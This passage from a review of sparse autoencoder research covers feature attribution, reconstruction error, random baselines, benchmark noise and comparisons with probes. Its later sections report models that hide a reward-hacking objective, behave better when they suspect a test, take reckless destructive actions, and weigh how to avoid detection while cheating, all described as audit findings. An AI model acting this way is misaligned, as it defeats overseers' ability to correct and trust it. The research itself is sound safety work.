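Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, such as the right answer and a plausible wrong one. It measures how much a small change to the residual stream in each direction would affect that difference. The estimate treats the rest of the model as linear, so it can miss effects that depend on how features interact. On two prompts where the team ablated every active feature, the ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.8 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation.

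In one of the two, Sonnet had to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The right answer is Sacramento, and the team compared it with Albany, the capital to which Sonnet gave the next-highest probability. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. These are the intermediate facts needed to work out the answer. Someone looking only at the most active features would have missed most of them, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd.

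The researchers then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This makes it less likely that the method merely picks out features related to the subject. Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used other wrong answers for comparison, they sometimes found features broadly related to trivia or geography. On some other prompts they found mainly features for the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened in layers that the autoencoder did not cover.

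A label based on the text that activates a feature may also reveal little about the feature's effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead used the model's weights to calculate which output tokens each feature would promote. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust", though this share depends on the chosen thresholds. They then ablated such features in Gemma and Llama models and measured the change in the score of the token each was predicted to promote. The change was larger than for a matched comparison feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Features that don't promote a coherent group may still matter, for instance by changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, but their effects are harder to describe.

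### What the reconstruction leaves out

Steering and ablation can test only the features in the dictionary. They miss the reconstruction error, which in Sonnet contained up to 35% of the variance of the activations. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that reconstruction error has structure, so it matters more than random noise would. A linear function of the original activations predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones.

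The predictable half of the error could include concepts that a larger dictionary would learn. The other half seemed to contain fewer such concepts, and autoencoders trained on it did worse, so adding features may not remove it. This half still accounted for a proportional share of the drop in performance when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction. An explanation built only from features can therefore miss part of what the model uses, even if every label is right.

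### Comparisons with neurons and random models

If Sonnet's features only copied neurons from earlier layers, the autoencoder would be unnecessary. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also had Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the labels to predict activity on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features than for the neurons. Because the features were chosen at random, this test avoids the selection problem of the four hand-picked ones.

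But neurons are a weak baseline because many are polysemantic. A high score could also come from regularities in the text rather than anything the model had learned. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with shuffled weights, most of the features either fired on a single token or were uninterpretable. Automated interpretability scores differed clearly between the shuffled model and the real one.

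In larger models, scores for feature labels mostly stopped separating trained models from random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested how well it could use the labels to recognise where the features fired. The random copies scored lower than the trained models at the smaller sizes, but the scores overlapped at the largest. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

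The control suggests where the readable features come from. Even in a random network, each token has a consistent starting vector, and most tokens are rare. Heap and colleagues show why a random layer might preserve this structure. If the input is a sum of a few active directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The same few parts are active, but they have new directions. An autoencoder can still recover them and find a feature for a particular word. Such a feature is easy to label but reflects nothing the model has learned.

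Features in random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, whereas those in trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. The interpretability scores did not reflect this difference. The result is therefore a strong objection to using average scores as evidence of learned concepts, but a weak objection to saying that a feature such as the code-error feature represents one, since that feature fires on "rihgt" in a program and not in ordinary prose.

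### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In the frozen-decoder version, the features' directions stay random and only the encoder is trained. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and only its threshold and the decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each direction can change during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.

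The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active features per token. The classification scores measure how accurately a linear probe detects a concept from the one or five most relevant features. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test copies feature values from one word to another. For example, it tries to change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping its answer for the language spoken there as French.

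| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification, one feature | Classification, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

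Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. Their summary compares the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better at one-feature classification in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20.

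The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point $\mathbf{u}$ can still become

$$0.8\,\mathbf{u}+0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1. Training can therefore give it a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68. So the editing test does seem to reward dictionaries whose directions have moved little from random ones.

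Their other experiment used synthetic activations with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them for the most common concepts. This fits the pattern in Sonnet, where common concepts got features first. But the synthetic task may be harder than the real one, because 20 concepts were active at once in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions for Gemma. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a related gap for autoencoders trained with little compute. Judged by reconstruction, they could look fully trained even when directions from different random seeds agreed hardly more than random dictionaries would.

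The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluation methods and state that their criticism is not a verdict on autoencoders themselves. The evidence better supports this narrower conclusion.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

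Some of these comparisons also depend on how noisy the tests are. Korznikov and colleagues took their classification and editing scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. For one-feature classification, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap between the fully trained autoencoder and the best frozen one was about 0.03, so a single run could easily have missed it. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, needs a difference of only 0.004. The editing score was just as repeatable, so this noise does not explain why the soft-frozen decoder did so well on it.

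Two other tests had worse problems. One measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, such as one trained on examples where all the doctors are men. The other measures whether removing the features for one category leaves the classifiers for related categories intact. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as the autoencoders trained. Chanin also tried the bias test on synthetic data with known features, where he could build a perfect autoencoder. At the standard setting, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. He recommends against using either test.

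Classification scores rose with the true quality of the synthetic autoencoders but reached their ceiling early. With 16 features, almost every trained autoencoder classified single concepts with more than 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across autoencoders. On real activations, Chanin compared four variants of one design, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. He could not check automated interpretability, the score most relevant to labels, against known features because synthetic activations have no accompanying text to label.

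## Using the features for safety work, compared with simpler methods

Anthropic wanted features mainly for safety work. For instance, if researchers could see when a model represents deception, they might catch a lie that they couldn't detect from its answer alone. Templeton and colleagues searched Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries for features related to possible harms and found ones for deception, power-seeking, bias, insecure code and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users regardless of the truth).

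One of these features activates on lavish praise. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally replied that it was an old idiom. With the feature fixed at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the saying brilliant and the user a genius.

In another test, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet said it had, though a transformer can't do this on request. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the team held this feature at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and said that it could not forget things. Steering with a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. But steering with some features made Sonnet write things that its safety training normally prevents.

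Templeton and colleagues claimed only that many of these features could plausibly be useful for safety. They were not surprised that the features existed, since Sonnet's training text is full of stories about betrayal and flattery. A deception feature may fire just because the conversation is about deception. For example, when users asked Sonnet about itself, the active features included one for AI that threatens humanity. The team pointed out that such a feature could fire when Sonnet explains that it was trained to be harmless. They thought it more important to learn when these features fire, which they left to later work.

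### The case for dictionaries over probes

Researchers already had simpler ways to find a concept in a model's activations. One is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations from labelled examples of the concept. Another is to take the average activations on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. Researchers can then steer the model by adding the resulting direction to its activations.

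Templeton and colleagues argued that dictionaries have two advantages. A probe can require new examples for every concept, whereas one training run gives a dictionary of millions of features, and a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find the right one. A dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, because it does not depend on researchers' assumptions about how the network represents things. The team would not have predicted that the internal-conflict feature would be active in the forgetting test. They also cited a network trained on the board game Othello, which represented each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, as researchers had first assumed.

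For a few concepts, the team compared features with directions made by subtraction, using the same handful of examples that had led them to the feature. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most. In most cases they also failed to steer Sonnet with the directions, even when steering with the feature worked. But the team had picked the cases, and using only a handful of examples put the simpler method at a severe disadvantage. They said that the simpler method might do better with more data, and that they did not yet know whether the features' advantage mattered in practice.

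### Tests with concepts chosen in advance

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on a much larger scale. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts per layer, sampled from the labels of Gemma Scope's features. Drawing the concepts from these labels should have favoured the autoencoders.

In the steering test, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. In the detection test, each method had to tell passages that contained the concept from passages that did not. Its score was the probability that it ranked a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.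 The methods that learn from labelled data had 144 examples per concept.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
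| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model to include the concept scored more than five times as high as steering with a feature. The difference in average activations also beat the features, though less decisively, winning on 59% of concepts when ties count as half a win. Using the labelled examples to choose the feature improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the features' labels had often pointed to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels, which tend to describe single words, explained part of the result. But choosing features this way did not improve steering, because a direction that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it. Linear probes are a clearer example, with nearly the best detection score and the worst steering score in the table.

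Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select features and write new labels, the features came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. The features can therefore do more than the 2025 scores showed. But LoRA had scored below prompting, and needing labelled data for each concept removes much of the efficiency advantage that Templeton and colleagues described.

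Detection received a more thorough test from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain any information that the activations lack. With plenty of good data, an ordinary probe should therefore do at least as well. Features could still help when data is scarce or unreliable, if they already separate the concepts that matter. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players by name, and ran them mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They made the tasks harder in four ways:

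- They cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the examples.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- On eight tasks, they tested the probes on text unlike the training text, such as translations.

Each feature-based probe was a classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The main test simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, to see whether adding feature-based probes to five ordinary methods would help. With normal data, this researcher would have chosen a feature-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would have fallen slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding the probes made no meaningful difference on average. Validation data is a poor guide when labels are wrong or the text has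 been changed, so for those cases a feature-based probe was compared directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, which did better on average.

One task was to recognise sentences that contain the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones (0.5 is chance), because it never fired on the French phrase. Users therefore cannot assume that other features will work in several languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Sonnet did.

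Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for features as classifiers, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why their own results differed. Anthropic had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas they had used only its value on the last token. When they switched to the highest value, the share of 60 tasks on which features beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from all the tokens.

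Templeton and colleagues suggested that features might work better than simpler methods when examples are few. In these results, features had no average advantage for detection even with few examples. The suggestion remains largely untested for steering, because *AxBench* gave its trained methods 144 examples.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published negative results of its own and lowered the priority of autoencoder research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains the decision. The team had expected probes built from a few readable features to generalise better to new kinds of text, but they mostly did not. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model through its features also gave poor results. In one partial exception, features made better classifiers for personal information, though not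 on English text alone. The team thought autoencoders had some use, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. Nanda also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

### Whether dictionaries are better for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied to these results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that in all of the failed tests, the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the method to detect, produce or remove it. They argue that dictionaries are best at finding which concept answers a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline. That researcher might not think to train a probe for surprise, but could find the connection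 by checking a dictionary's long list of candidate concepts against the data.

This distinction fits the evidence fairly well, and Google DeepMind's team reached much the same view. They call autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but recommend building a dataset when there is a clear thing to study. However, Peng and colleagues rely mainly on examples where dictionaries succeeded, and these don't show that simpler methods would have failed.

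Kantamneni and colleagues compared features with logistic regression in two cases. In a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. In a second dataset, a feature that fired on punctuation led them to notice that AI-written passages tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. They found both problems through features, then discovered that logistic regression would have revealed them too. However, a feature was clearly more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. Logistic regression also needs a labelled dataset, which someone auditing a model for unknown problems may lack.

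The best-known discoveries since 2024 concern how a model computes an answer, and Anthropic's researchers made them with a different kind of network. A sparse autoencoder reads and rebuilds the same activations, so it describes what a model represents at one point but not how the model got there. A transcoder reads the input $\mathbf{x}$ of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e)+\mathbf{b}_d$$

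Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. Suppose that feature $i$ in an early layer writes to the residual stream in direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and that feature $j$ in a later layer reads it with weights $\mathbf{e}_j$. If researchers hold the model's normalisation fixed at its values for one prompt, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j)$$

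If a feature has strength 3 and its inner product with a later feature is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the later feature's input. With ordinary autoencoders at two points in the model, the original MLP layers lie in between, so the effect of one feature depends on everything else that is active. If researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, they can follow features from token to token. Linking features across the whole model this way is called circuit tracing. Anthropic's 2025 version used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. This also helps with concepts that a model spreads over more than one layer.

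With this method, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line before it began writing it. Researchers later found the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6 by a different method, so the finding doesn't depend on transcoders. Transcoders leave part of the computation unexplained, and Google DeepMind's team found that they had similar strengths and weaknesses to autoencoders.

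### Features in audits of later models

Discovery should matter most in an audit for hidden problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using methods that included autoencoder features, searches of the training data and carefully designed prompts. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Features helped, but they were not the only way to succeed. Google DeepMind's team noted that the training data contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search, and doubted that this would work on a real hidden goal.

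OpenAI used features to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a model's features before and after such training. The feature that most strongly controlled the behaviour represented a toxic persona, which suggests that the model had learned to play a character. Steering towards the feature produced misaligned answers, and steering away from it reduced them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction that controlled the same behaviour in open models by subtracting one set of average activations from another. This simpler method worked once researchers had examples of the behaviour, but OpenAI could also look at which ordinary text activated its feature, which gave a clue to what the feature meant.

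Anthropic has also used features to test new models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the 2025 report on that model's safety tests, describes 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it said that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and looked for features that had become more active in such scenarios. These included features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. They suppressed ten features and four directions made by subtraction. One of the directions came from just two sentences, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the fourteen made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often.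 Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios, compared with about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. Suppressing ten random features never had that effect.

Google DeepMind's team observed that, despite years of work on autoencoders, the best result came from a direction based on a single pair of prompts. This is good evidence that a simple method was enough, but it is not a controlled ranking, because Anthropic's researchers tuned the steering strengths informally and gave all the features the same length without doing so for the other directions. In longer simulated conversations, a feature and a direction made by subtraction each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour.

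Researchers could tell without the features that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, because it often wrote that it was being tested. The features showed that related concepts had grown stronger during training, and suppressing them gave evidence that these concepts affected the model's behaviour. When researchers used the features to predict which responses of an earlier version would be misaligned, without any steering, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. On another set of scenarios, about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 behaved well whichever direction they suppressed.

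Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview examines features for "transgressive action" in cases where the model acted too aggressively. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Monitoring the model's behavior would reveal the actions but might miss this awareness. As with the deception feature in the first Sonnet study, though, a model can represent an action as wrong without having a harmful goal. The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Sonnet 5 also mentions tests much more often than earlier models, so its output is also evidence that it makes this distinction.

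### The tools that laboratories now use

Anthropic's newer audits also use a tool that describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words. The other, cut down to its earlier layers, learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. These natural language autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance. Unlike a dictionary, they are not limited to a fixed list of features, and nobody has to label their output. But they need a language model to write a paragraph for each activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only a few matrix operations.

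During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the new tool helped researchers explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, descriptions of its activations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection.

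Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the 2025 model with the hidden objective. AI agents using the new tool found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. But the descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check important findings with other methods, such as steering, circuit tracing and searches of the training data.

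Anthropic therefore uses dictionaries alongside several other tools. Google DeepMind's team recommends starting with prompts, steering vectors, probes and the model's written reasoning, and turning to more complex methods only if these fail. Nanda told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. Even so, his team released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries in December 2025.
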